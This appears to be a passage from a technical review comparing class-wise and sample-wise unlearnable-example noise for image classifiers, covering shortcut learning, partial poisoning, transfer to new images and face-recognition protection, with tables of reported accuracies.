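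Zhu and colleagues found that autoregressive noise patterns within a class had a cosine similarity of only 0.0012, so the patterns share almost no common direction that a linear model could use. But when the researchers fitted bell-shaped distributions to the patterns, the distance between the distributions for different classes was 0.0353, compared with 0.0002 for two halves of the same class. Unlike cosine similarity, this distance reflects how values vary together. The patterns in a class therefore seem to share a relationship between neighbouring values, though not the values themselves. Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods of an image, so they are well suited to detecting such a relationship.

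Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that linear separability helps but is not necessary, and that "simple" may describe effective noise better than "linearly separable". They point out that a two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network, which they do not describe as convolutional, correctly labelled 96.75% of images with autoregressive noise, compared with 57.33% of clean images.

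Linear separability isn't always enough to make a network learn the noise. Yu and colleagues tried to show that it was by making noise designed only to be separable. Their synthetic noise lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%, but only when they built the patterns from patches of 8 by 8 pixels, in which neighbouring pixels have the same value. Without the patches, the patterns were still separable, but a network trained with random crops and flips reached high test accuracy. The crops probably shifted the fine detail so much that its link to the label was hard to learn.

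Class-wise random noise has no patches, yet in tests by Zhu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise, using crops and flips, reached 11.02% accuracy. All 5,000 images of a class have the same pattern, so the network gets many examples of every shifted and flipped copy. Sharing one pattern may therefore make up for the pattern's lack of structure.

In their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly, for patterns that the owner makes without gradients. Their category includes synthetic and autoregressive noise but excludes error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise. It is useful for sorting methods by how they are made, but not by how they work, since linear models separate most optimised noise as easily as class patterns drawn at random.

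### Tests that swap the noise between pictures

A linear model's success shows that the shortcut exists, but a deep network might not use it. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 and then tested it on held-out inputs in which the noise and the picture disagreed. For example, they put the noise of a bird image on a picture of a ship, and counted how often the network answered "bird" and how often it answered "ship". The results, in per cent, were:

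| Test input | Answer counted as correct | Class-wise random | Class-wise error-minimizing | Sample-wise error-minimizing | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | label of the picture | 10.46 | 9.60 | 10.00 | 13.63 |
| Noise without a picture | label of the noise | 100 | 100 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Noise on a picture of another class | label of the noise | 100 | 100 | 99.91 | 99.53 |
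| Noise on a picture of another class | label of the picture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Noise plus random changes of ±32/255 | label of the noise | 17.96 | 99.20 | 84.84 | 10.14 |

The networks almost always predicted the label that matched the noise rather than the picture. The sample-wise column is strong evidence against the early claim that sample-wise noise has no link to the label. The network gave the right label for patterns made for other images, which it could not have done if it had only memorised the pattern of each training image.

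The last row shows that the networks do not all use the noise in the same way. A linear rule can still easily separate class-wise random patterns after random changes of ±32/255. By the same reasoning as in the first calculation, those changes spread the patterns about 0.13 along any direction, while each class lies 1.2 from the midpoint. But the trained ResNet-18 fell to 17.96%, so it had evidently not learned that rule. With class-wise error-minimizing noise it scored 99.20%. Linear separability is therefore a good guide to whether a shortcut exists, but not to how the network detects it.

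In an earlier backdoor experiment by Huang and colleagues, random and error-minimizing patterns reliably controlled the network's answer only when most of the training images carried noise. This fits the shortcut explanation, because the network can lower its loss on a clean image only by learning something about the picture. Error-maximizing patterns needed far fewer poisoned images. Huang and colleagues suggest that these images are hard to classify, so the network adjusts more to them and retains more of the noise.

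### The noise has to come first

A network that ends up relying on the noise may first learn a good deal about the pictures. When Huang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with class-wise random noise, it learned useful features for about the first 15 epochs (passes through the training set) before its test accuracy collapsed. Stopping at that point would have produced a working model. With error-minimizing noise, whether class-wise or sample-wise, test accuracy stayed low throughout.

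In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared error-minimizing, error-maximizing and randomly generated noise over 100 epochs. They measured how fast the network learned each poison by the first epoch in which its training loss fell below 0.5, an arbitrary threshold at which the network typically gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. The poisons that it learned faster had lower peak test accuracy, the highest reached at any point in training. This matters when training stops early, since one poison was seven times less effective when training ended at epoch 8.

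A network probably learns the noise instead of the pictures because it learns little more once the noise has brought its loss close to zero. If it learns the noise slowly, the loss stays high for longer and it learns about the pictures in the meantime.

A pattern's strength depends on more than how quickly the network learns it. The network generally learned class patterns faster when they had more patches, but the strongest patterns had only four or 16. Smooth patterns were weaker than patches overall, and those with more of the higher-frequency waves took longer to learn and allowed higher peak test accuracy.

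Zhu and colleagues found further evidence that noise is easier to learn than pictures. At a very low learning rate (the size of each weight update), ResNet-18 could not fit clean CIFAR-10 in the usual time, but it reached 100% training accuracy on poisoned images. They also recorded the best test accuracy at any epoch across four learning rates. For ResNet-18 this was 79.30% with class-wise random noise, 49.03% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, 40.80% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 32.06% with four-patch class patterns. With each of these poisons, test accuracy was between 10% and 14% at the end of training at the usual learning rate. Sharing a pattern across a class therefore doesn't guarantee that a network learns it before the pictures. The peaks are a best case for the trainer, who would need clean test images to know when to stop.

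Even at the end of training, some networks retain more about the pictures than their test accuracy suggests. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer in their 2023 study, accuracy reached 66.79% with class-wise random noise, but only with weights from early in training, because later epochs damaged the useful features. With NTGA and the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues, the features kept improving during training even though test accuracy without this retraining stayed low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that error-maximizing noise consists of features that networks use to classify pictures, so a network trained on it learns these features but connects them to the wrong labels. It is therefore fair to say that networks learn the noise instead of the pictures with class-wise error-minimizing noise, which left features no better than random ones,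 but this is too strong for error-maximizing noise.

### When the early layers are already trained

These experiments trained networks from random weights, so every layer could adapt to the noise. Many trainers instead start with a network pre-trained on other images and adjust only part of it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) finds that the noise does not dominate if the early layers are pre-trained and stay frozen. The features in those networks remained unusually consistent from layer to layer, unlike in networks trained from scratch on the same kind of noise.

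The paper attributes this to frequency, meaning how quickly values change across an image. Pre-trained early layers respond mainly to the slow changes that make up most of a natural picture, and filter out medium- and high-frequency noise. The later layers then receive too little noise to use it as a shortcut. If this is right, patterns with large patches or smooth waves should pass through frozen layers more easily than patterns that look like static, whether the owner makes one for each class or one for each image.

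## Which kind lowers test accuracy more?

When both are made with the same recipe, class-wise noise usually lowers test accuracy more than sample-wise noise. Across different recipes, neither kind is consistently more effective. Some sample-wise methods are weaker than all the common class-wise patterns, while others reduce accuracy to below random guessing.

Huang and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2021. They poisoned the whole CIFAR-10 training set with random, error-maximizing and error-minimizing noise, testing class-wise and sample-wise versions of each, and tracked the network's accuracy on clean test images during training.

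| Noise | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Random | little effect | accuracy collapses after about 15 epochs |
| Error-maximizing | little effect | accuracy peaks at about 50%, then falls |
| Error-minimizing | below 23%, low throughout | below 23%, low throughout |

All three kinds of noise worked when every image in a class had the same pattern, including random noise, which needs no optimisation. Only error-minimizing noise also worked when each image had its own pattern.

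Stopping training at about epoch 15 of the 60 that Huang and colleagues used protects a model from class-wise random noise, provided the trainer has clean images to tell when to stop. Held-back training images carry the same ten patterns, so accuracy on them would stay high even as accuracy on clean images fell sharply. Against class-wise error-maximizing noise, even a perfectly timed stop gives only about 50% accuracy. Against error-minimizing noise, these runs had no good epoch to stop at, although Zhu and colleagues later got peaks of between 40% and 50% by trying other learning rates.

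### Error-minimizing noise by form

Error-minimizing noise is the fairest way to compare class-wise and sample-wise perturbations because it works in both forms. The table gives the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18, in per cent, after training on fully poisoned data. The first four rows come from Huang and colleagues, and the last two come from a 2023 rerun by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.

| Dataset | Trained on clean images (sample-wise / class-wise test) | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
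|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.02 / 95.98 | 8.22 | 9.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77 / 94.95 | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96 / 70.50 | 14.81 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet subset | 60.42 / 76.52 | 12.20 | 2.70 |
| CIFAR-10, rerun | 94.37 | 24.56 | 14.49 |
| CIFAR-100, rerun | 74.14 | 8.11 | 1.72 |

The two ImageNet accuracies are not directly comparable, because the sample-wise experiment used only a fifth of the training images. The network kept about 20% of the accuracy it reached with clean training data when the noise was sample-wise, and less than 4% when it was class-wise. Class-wise noise still looks much stronger, but some of the difference may come from the smaller training set.

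Huang and colleagues also trained three other networks on each dataset, all with noise made on ResNet-18. Class-wise noise gave the lower accuracy in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were on SVHN, where accuracy was below 10% with either form. Accuracy varied less between networks with class-wise noise. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 13.45% to 16.93% with class-wise noise and from 18.89% to 29.00% with sample-wise noise. The 29.00% was on VGG-11, an older and simpler design than ResNet.

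In the 2021 tests, the gap in test accuracy between class-wise and sample-wise noise was widest on the datasets with 100 classes. The gap was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 11 on CIFAR-100, where random guessing scores only 1%. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class instead of 5,000. With sample-wise noise, the network has to learn what 500 different patterns have in common, while with class-wise noise it sees the same pattern 500 times. The ImageNet test would also fit this explanation, because it used a fifth of the subset, or about 260 images per class, but none of these experiments deliberately varied the number of images per class. In the 2023 rerun, the gap was smaller on CIFAR-100 (about 6 points) than on CIFAR-10 (about 10), which weakens this explanation.

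Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the noise that Huang and colleagues had released. Sample-wise noise lowered accuracy by 4.6 points less than in the original test, and class-wise noise by 1.9 points more. Class-wise noise was stronger in both tests, but the gap grew from 3.5 points to 10. Both groups trained for 60 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.025 in the original test and 0.1 in the repeat. Ordinary training choices can therefore shift these figures by several points, so a gap of three or four points between poisons from different papers is little evidence that one is stronger.

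Giving each class two patterns instead of one weakened the poison. When Huang and colleagues randomly assigned each image one of its class's two patterns, ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 16.42% to 25.41%. Accuracy was lower, at 19.93%, with 50,000 separate patterns, so the poison does not weaken steadily as the noise becomes more varied. The sample-wise procedure fits each pattern to its own image, which probably makes up for some of the lost repetition.

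### Why error-maximizing noise failed in one paper and worked in another

In 2021 Huang and colleagues concluded that error-minimizing noise was the only kind that worked sample-wise. Fowl and colleagues contradicted this the same year. Their sample-wise error-maximizing noise lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, below any result Huang and colleagues reported for that dataset, class-wise or sample-wise.

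Both groups started from a trained surrogate and changed each image to raise the surrogate's loss on it. They differed in how hard they searched for these changes and in what they targeted.

Huang and colleagues took 20 gradient steps per image, and Fowl and colleagues took 250. Liu and colleagues attribute the later noise's success to the extra steps. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, the published code of Fowl and colleagues also repeats the search from eight starting points, for up to 2,000 steps per image. A trained network usually misclassifies an image after only a few steps, so the noise from Huang and colleagues was probably good enough to fool the surrogate. But fooling a trained network is easier than misleading a new one. The extra steps presumably add more of the wrong class's features to the image, until there are enough for a new network to learn from.

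The choice of wrong label also matters. In their strongest version, Fowl and colleagues chose one wrong label for each class in advance, so that the birds, for example, might all move towards "frog" instead of scattering over several classes. A network trained on these images learns to associate frog features with the label "bird" and tends to call a clean frog a bird, which is how test accuracy can fall below 10%.

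In later tests, the noise lowered test accuracy, but not always more than the alternatives did. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 7.96% on CIFAR-10 in 2023. On CIFAR-100, they made the noise with three starting points instead of eight and measured 5.93%, well above random guessing and higher than with class-wise error-minimizing noise (1.72%) or class-wise random noise (1.30%). In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured 19.11% on CIFAR-10 with the released code and their own training settings.

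### Is a score below random guessing better?

Whether a test accuracy of 6.25% is better than 10% depends on the owner's goal. Liu et al. sort earlier papers into two groups. Huang et al., Yu et al., and others consider a poison best when accuracy is closest to random guessing, which would mean that the network learned nothing. Fowl et al. and Sandoval-Segura et al. aim for the lowest possible accuracy.

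An owner who wants to sabotage a model may prefer the lower score. For an owner who wants to keep a model from learning from their pictures, a test accuracy of 6.25% is a bad sign, because a network can't reliably do worse than chance unless it has learned to tell the classes apart. Liu and colleagues, who favor lower accuracy, point to self-ensemble protection, a sample-wise method that makes the network map one class to another. A trainer with a few clean images could in principle discover that mapping and reverse it.

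In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained networks on class-wise and sample-wise poisons, with the same training settings for every poison. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 and for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides a picture into small squares and learns how they relate.

| Noise | Form | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.37 | 84.99 |
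| Random | class-wise | 10.03 | 29.66 |
| Four patches | class-wise | 10.32 | 15.00 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 14.49 | 12.19 |
| One-pixel Shortcut | class-wise | 15.35 | 21.58 |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | sample-wise | 7.96 | 31.33 |
| Autoregressive | sample-wise | 13.77 | 17.13 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 24.56 | 25.39 |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | sample-wise | 25.75 | 29.40 |
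| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 26.86 | 28.24 |
| NTGA | sample-wise | 40.78 | 32.67 |

On ResNet-18, test accuracy under the four class-wise poisons varied by only about five points, while under the sample-wise poisons it ranged from 8% to 41%. A data owner can therefore get a strong class-wise poison without choosing the pattern carefully, whereas the strength of a sample-wise poison depends heavily on the method. The ranking was different on the transformer. The error-maximizing noise that was strongest on ResNet-18 was the second weakest on the transformer, and class-wise random noise lowered accuracy by almost 20 points less than it had on ResNet-18. Class-wise error-minimizing noise was the strongest poison on the transformer and kept test accuracy below 15% on both models.

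### Newer methods of both forms

By 2026, sample-wise methods had closed much of the gap with class-wise methods on datasets with 100 classes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Perturbation-Induced Linearization, a sample-wise method that uses a linear surrogate and takes little compute, lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on a 100-class ImageNet subset. The last two figures are slightly lower than the class-wise results of 2021. The ImageNet perturbations were also limited to 8/255, half the limit Huang and colleagues used.

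Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, present a method that trains a small network to spread the noise over all frequencies. They compare it with five others and label each as class-wise or sample-wise. With ResNet-18 they report:

| Method | Form, according to Cai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | class-wise | 9.41 | 1.10 |
| Provably Unlearnable Examples | class-wise | 10.62 | 2.62 |
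| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | class-wise | 13.54 | 9.00 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 16.42 | 3.95 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | sample-wise | 10.03 | 1.21 |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | sample-wise | 13.25 | 8.35 |

Neither form clearly leads in this table, but some of its figures seem to come from earlier papers. For error-minimizing noise, 10 of the 12 results that Cai and colleagues share with Huang and colleagues match the 2021 class-wise figures to the last digit, which would be very unlikely in a fresh run. The 13.54% for synthetic noise is also the figure that Yu and colleagues published, whereas reruns gave 25.75% in 2023 and, according to Liu and colleagues, 23.92% in 2026. The older methods may therefore look stronger here than they would if retrained under the same conditions as FUSE.

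Some perturbations are also hard to classify as class-wise or sample-wise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count synthetic noise as sample-wise because each image has its own pattern, but Cai and colleagues count it as class-wise because patterns within a class are similar. FUSE computes its noise from each image, though its inventors call it class-wise.

A larger perturbation budget adds little to a method as strong as FUSE. Cai and colleagues found that FUSE left ResNet-18 with 11.00% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, compared with 9.41% at 8/255. Both results are so close to random guessing that test accuracy can no longer separate good methods from better ones.

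Neither form has lowered accuracy much when the model was already well trained. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the last visual layers of CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, on poisoned CIFAR-10. CLIP scored 79.21% before fine-tuning and 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images. It reached 90.19% with class-wise error-minimizing noise and 90.49% with the sample-wise Transferable Unlearnable Examples. FUSE lowered accuracy the most, to 86.24%. All the low accuracies in the earlier tables come from networks that started with random weights.

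### What a low test accuracy hides

A network with a low score may still have learned useful features, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured by retraining only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. They did this for four network designs, with the following test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

| Where the fixed layers come from | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
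| Random weights, no training | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Sample-wise error-maximizing noise (Fowl and colleagues) | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |

Class-wise random noise (10.03%) and sample-wise error-maximizing noise (7.96%) gave the lowest ResNet-18 accuracy among these poisons but left by far the most usable features. Error-minimizing noise left hardly any, although its sample-wise form looked weaker. The kind of noise matters much more here than whether the images share a pattern. Class-wise error-minimizing noise damaged the features more than the sample-wise form did in all four networks, by roughly five to seven points.

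These results are best cases for the trainer, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved the network after every epoch, retrained the last layer of each version and reported the highest test accuracy. With class-wise random noise, a trainer who kept only the finished network would get lower accuracy. The trainer also needs the 5,000 clean images. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only 5,000 clean images, and it scored 68.78%, almost the same as the repaired network in the last row. The retraining test is therefore better evidence of what the network learned from the protected pictures than of a useful way to get a good model.

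The results also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the network trained on class-wise random noise again learned good features, reaching 47.41% accuracy after retraining, compared with 8.13% for random weights, 10.32% for class-wise error-minimizing noise and 16.12% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise. On SVHN, class-wise random noise led to worse features (27.35%) than those of an untrained network (32.05%). Of the four poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried on SVHN, only error-maximizing noise left useful features, with 87.06% accuracy after retraining.

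### When part of the training set is clean

Both forms lose most of their effect on overall accuracy when a fifth of CIFAR-10 is clean, and the same holds when more of it is. Huang and colleagues compared each mixture with training on its clean part alone, and ResNet-18 scored, in per cent:

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
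| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | 94.24 |
| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | 92.99 |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | 91.10 |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.23 |
| 100% | | 19.93 | 16.42 |

Test accuracy under class-wise and sample-wise noise differed by at most one percentage point unless all the training images carried noise. In every mixture of clean and poisoned images, the poisoned images raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3 points.

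Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2026. Let α be the poisoned share of the training set, η the learning rate, and L_c and L_u the average losses on the clean and the poisoned images. One small training step then changes the clean loss by about

−η ∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c].

The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that loss fastest. If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the poisoned images drop out, which leaves

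−η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖².

When 80% of the images are poisoned, each step lowers the clean loss a fifth as much as a step on clean images alone. But one pass through all 50,000 images has five times as many steps as one pass through the 10,000 clean ones, so the network learns about as much from the clean images in each epoch as it would without the poisoned ones.

The argument depends on the gradients being at right angles throughout training, but Liu and colleagues' measurements support this only for later epochs. They trained ResNet-18 on fully poisoned data and compared the gradient for clean images with the gradient for their poisoned copies. Before training, the cosine similarity, which is 0 for a right angle, was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight methods. After one epoch it was about 1 for five of the methods, including error-maximizing and autoregressive noise. By epoch 10 it was within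 0.1 of zero for all eight. Early in training, many poisoned images therefore push the network in much the same direction as clean ones, which may be why they help a little.

With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the kind of noise matters more. The 5,000 clean images alone gave Liu and colleagues 68.78%. Adding 45,000 poisoned images raised this to:

- 70.37% with error-minimizing noise;
- 71.49% with NTGA;
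- 74.30% with synthetic noise;
- 74.81% with Perturbation-Induced Linearization;
- 74.86% with robust error-minimizing noise;
- 80.40% with the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues;
- 82.47% with self-ensemble protection.

The error-minimizing noise here is probably sample-wise, because it left ResNet-18 at 24.82% accuracy on fully poisoned data, close to the result of the 2023 sample-wise rerun. Differences of a point or two may be chance, since accuracy with this noise was higher at 50% poisoned (89.45%) than at 30% (88.72%). The gain of more than 11 points from error-maximizing noise is too large to be chance. It agrees with the last-layer test, in which error-maximizing noise left the most features to recover. Data owners who use error-maximizing noise therefore let the trainer learn much of what they meant to withhold.

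Poisoning a whole class works differently from poisoning the same number of images at random, because no clean examples of that class remain. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the "bird" class, class-wise noise lowered accuracy somewhat more than sample-wise noise. The network mistook birds for other animals or vehicles but did not start mistaking other things for birds. This would be expected if it had learned to recognize birds by the added pattern, which clean test images lack. Huang and colleagues got similar results when they poisoned several classes at once. In 2026, Liu and colleagues also found that Perturbation-Induced Linearization lowered accuracy mainly on the poisoned class.

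## Does the noise work on images it was not made for?

Someone who posts a few new photographs every week can reuse one pattern if the noise is class-wise. Sample-wise noise requires a new computation for each photograph, unless a trained network can produce the pattern or one made for an older photograph still works. Either way, they know nothing about the trainer, who may give the photograph a different label or use no labels.

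### Reusing a pattern on new pictures

Huang and colleagues made a noise pattern for each CIFAR-10 class from a fifth of the training images and added the patterns to all 50,000. ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 16.42%. The patterns must also have worked on the other 40,000 images, because otherwise they would have served as clean training data and the model would have scored about 94%.

Huang and colleagues also tested ImageNet patterns on CIFAR-10. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, computed a pattern for each class, and gave each CIFAR-10 class the pattern of the ImageNet class that looked most like it. Airplanes got the airliner pattern, horses the zebra pattern and deer the ox pattern. Three networks trained on the result (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) all ended with about 10% accuracy on clean test images. Unlike networks trained with patterns made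 on CIFAR-10 itself, they learned some useful features in the first epoch. Huang and colleagues suspect that noise fitted to a narrow class such as zebras works less well on a broad one such as horses. When only the airplanes, cars, ships and trucks had ImageNet patterns added, the network failed on those four classes and recognised the other six as usual.

Matching the noise to the images may not have mattered much, since class patterns drawn at random, without using any images, also bring accuracy down to about 10% by the end of training. A good match might make the network learn the noise sooner, but Huang and colleagues did not try a shuffled matching, which would have shown whether it does.

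The best evidence for sample-wise noise comes from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They made sample-wise error-minimizing noise as usual, then gave each image the noise made for another image, from either the same class or a different one. They did the same with the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues and with their own new method. The table gives the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 in per cent.

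| Dataset and noise | Own noise | Noise of another image in the class | Noise of an image from another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error-minimizing | 15.88 | 30.74 | 30.15 or 33.91 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 14.07 | 13.59 | 13.15 |
| CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues | 10.67 | 10.16 | 10.90 |
| CIFAR-100, error-minimizing | 6.59 | 21.63 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 2.13 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

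Ren and colleagues give two different figures for the same CIFAR-10 swap. Error-minimizing noise loses part of its strength on a new image, but an accuracy of 31% is still far below the 93.79% on clean data. This fits the earlier finding that the patterns within a class have something in common. The shared part still predicts the label after the swap, while the part fitted to the individual image no longer helps. Swaps between classes work for the same reason, presumably because Ren and colleagues gave all the images of a class the noise of one other class. If they had drawn the noise from all the other classes at random, it would hardly have predicted the label, and accuracy with synthetic noise could not have stayed at 13%.

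Moving the noise to another dataset gave similar results. On a reduced version of SVHN with 5,000 house-number digits per class, error-minimizing noise made for those digits reduced accuracy to 11.64%, and noise made for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles reduced it to 27.59%. Synthetic noise, which does not depend on the images, reduced it to 8.46% and 9.58%.

The method that Ren and colleagues propose makes optimised noise behave more like synthetic noise. They add a term to the loss that measures how well the patterns separate by class. For each class k it takes the average pattern c_k and the average distance σ_k of the class's patterns from c_k. For each pair of classes it then computes

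(σ_i + σ_j) / d(c_i, c_j),

where d is the distance between the two averages, and takes the mean over all pairs. The value is small when each class's patterns lie close together and far from those of other classes. A class-wise pattern makes it exactly zero, because every image has the same noise and σ is zero, so the term pushes sample-wise noise towards the class-wise form. Noise made this way for CIFAR-10 left between 9.77% and 11.29% on the reduced SVHN.

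If the new dataset has more classes than the old one, Ren and colleagues make extra patterns by mixing pairs of existing ones, weighting one by α and the other by 1 − α. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so two values of α per pair would give the 90 extra patterns that CIFAR-100 needs. If both patterns are within the perturbation budget, so is their mixture.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether sample-wise noise transfers. They made noise for the "ship" images of CIFAR-10 and added those ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The network reached 60% accuracy on clean test ships early in training but failed on them by the end. The researchers suspect the early success came from features that ships share with other classes in CIFAR-100. Only the surrounding classes changed, and each ship kept the noise made for it, so this experiment is weaker evidence about whether the noise works on new images.

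### Generator networks

A data owner can also train a network to produce the noise. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, use one that takes a picture and outputs a pattern of the same size, with every value kept within ±ε by the last layer. A new upload then needs a single pass through the generator instead of repeated gradient steps. The noise is sample-wise, but the generator's only input is the picture, so the owner needs labels to train it but not to protect new photographs. It presumably works by recognising roughly what is in the picture and adding the matching kind of noise.

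Liu, Wang and Gao report that the generator protects images it has not seen, even when trained on a fairly small share of the data. Feng and colleagues had already used a similar generator in DeepConfuse in 2019, but did not discuss whether it would work on new images.

*Segue* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a noise generator for photographs of faces. The generator takes a photograph and a 16-bit code for the person, which can distinguish 65,536 people. All photographs of one person share the same code, so their noise patterns probably have a common part, much like a class-wise pattern. A generator trained on ten people can produce noise for a dataset of 50 without retraining. On ten people from VGGFace2, the trainer's network scored 11.50% with Segue's noise and 20.50% with the best rival method's, where guessing gives 10%. Segue was also about a thousand times faster than methods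 that compute noise by gradient steps.

Segue also works without names. A separate network extracts features from the faces, a clustering algorithm groups them, and the group number replaces the name. According to the paper, grouping errors do not affect transfer to other datasets and networks as long as more than 80% of the grouping is correct. The owner must still know how many people the dataset contains.

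Li and colleagues describe LLock, whose generator can run in reverse so that someone with permission can make the protected images usable again. *MUGEN* (2026) mentions two generators that use written descriptions of a class or concept, and notes that tests of how well they transfer have mostly been limited to images.

### Protecting 50 faces among 10,575

The face study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to the case of the person with weekly uploads. They chose 50 people from WebFace as the users to protect, and made error-minimizing noise from photographs of 100 other people in CelebA. They added the noise to all the training photographs of the 50 and left those of the other 10,525 people unchanged. The trained network recognised the 50 in 16% of their clean test photographs and everyone else in 86%.

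That is a large drop, although 16% is still far above chance with more than 10,000 people. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the noise was class-wise or sample-wise, so the result supports making noise on other people's photographs but does not show which form works better.

The noise was much less effective against face verification, in which the system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The model trained on the 50 protected and 10,525 clean people still verified the protected people well, though somewhat less well than the others. Verification needs a network that can compare faces in general, and the network can learn this from other people's clean photographs. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough. Verification collapsed only when all of WebFace carried noise. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect decisions and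 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

A company can therefore still train a good face-comparison model on other people's photographs and use it on a protected user, even though that user can stop a network from learning to recognize them as a class.

### Which label will the trainer use?

In all of these tests, the trainer uses the labels that the owner had in mind. This is reasonable in face recognition, since both would label a photograph by the person in it. For most other pictures, the owner has to guess the trainer's labels. One trainer may label a photograph of a robin "bird", another "animal" and a third the exact species.

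Class-wise noise probably works better when the trainer's classes are broader than the owner's than when they are narrower. If birds carry one pattern and frogs another, a trainer who labels both "animal" still gets two patterns that predict the label perfectly. If the trainer sorts the birds by species, the bird pattern does not help predict the species, and the network can lower its loss only by learning from the pictures. Sample-wise noise should have the same weakness, because whatever the patterns of a class have in common identifies the owner's class rather than the species.

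*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tests a harsher case, in which the owner's labels are mostly wrong. A network trained on ImageNet guessed a label for each picture, and the noise followed these guesses, which often disagreed with the labels the trainer used later. The method proposed in the paper ignores labels and works as follows:

1. Run all the pictures through a pre-trained network and record their features.
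2. Sort the pictures into ten groups with similar features.
3. For each group, train a small generator to output one pattern that moves the features of every picture in the group towards the centre of a different group.
4. Add that pattern to every picture in the group.

The result is a class-wise pattern that uses the owner's own groups instead of classes. The table shows ResNet-18's clean test accuracy (%) on 37 pet breeds, food photographs, and the first 100 ImageNet classes. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual.

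| Noise | Pets | Food | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.31 | 78.97 | 77.76 |
| Error-minimizing | 52.96 | 75.47 | 74.20 |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 50.86 | 75.07 | 73.76 |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 52.60 | 74.80 | 74.69 |
| One pattern per group, features from ResNet-50 | 12.21 | 55.29 | 54.80 |
| One pattern per group, features from CLIP | 4.69 | 19.07 | 39.78 |

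With wrong labels, the older methods lost nearly all their effect. Using one pattern per group worked much better, especially with CLIP features, but about half of the original accuracy remained on ImageNet.

How this noise works is less obvious than for ordinary class-wise noise. With ten patterns for 37 breeds, a network that relied on the pattern alone could get at most about 27% of pictures right (10 in 37). But the trained network scored more than 60% on test pictures that carried the noise, so it must also have learned something about the animals, though what it learned stopped working without the noise.

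The paper also reports that accuracy stayed close to random guessing when the trainer regrouped the pet breeds into 5 to 36 classes. The researchers tested a version of the method that used a larger CLIP model on two commercial services whose training methods they could not see. On a dataset of car models, it lowered accuracy from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu PaddlePaddle. Error-minimizing noise left accuracy at about 44% on both, so it hardly worked on Azure.

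A trainer could also use the images for something other than classification. *When Priors Backfire* applies noise computed for CIFAR-10 classification to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It reports better protection than synthetic noise on five classes.

### Clean pictures of the same class

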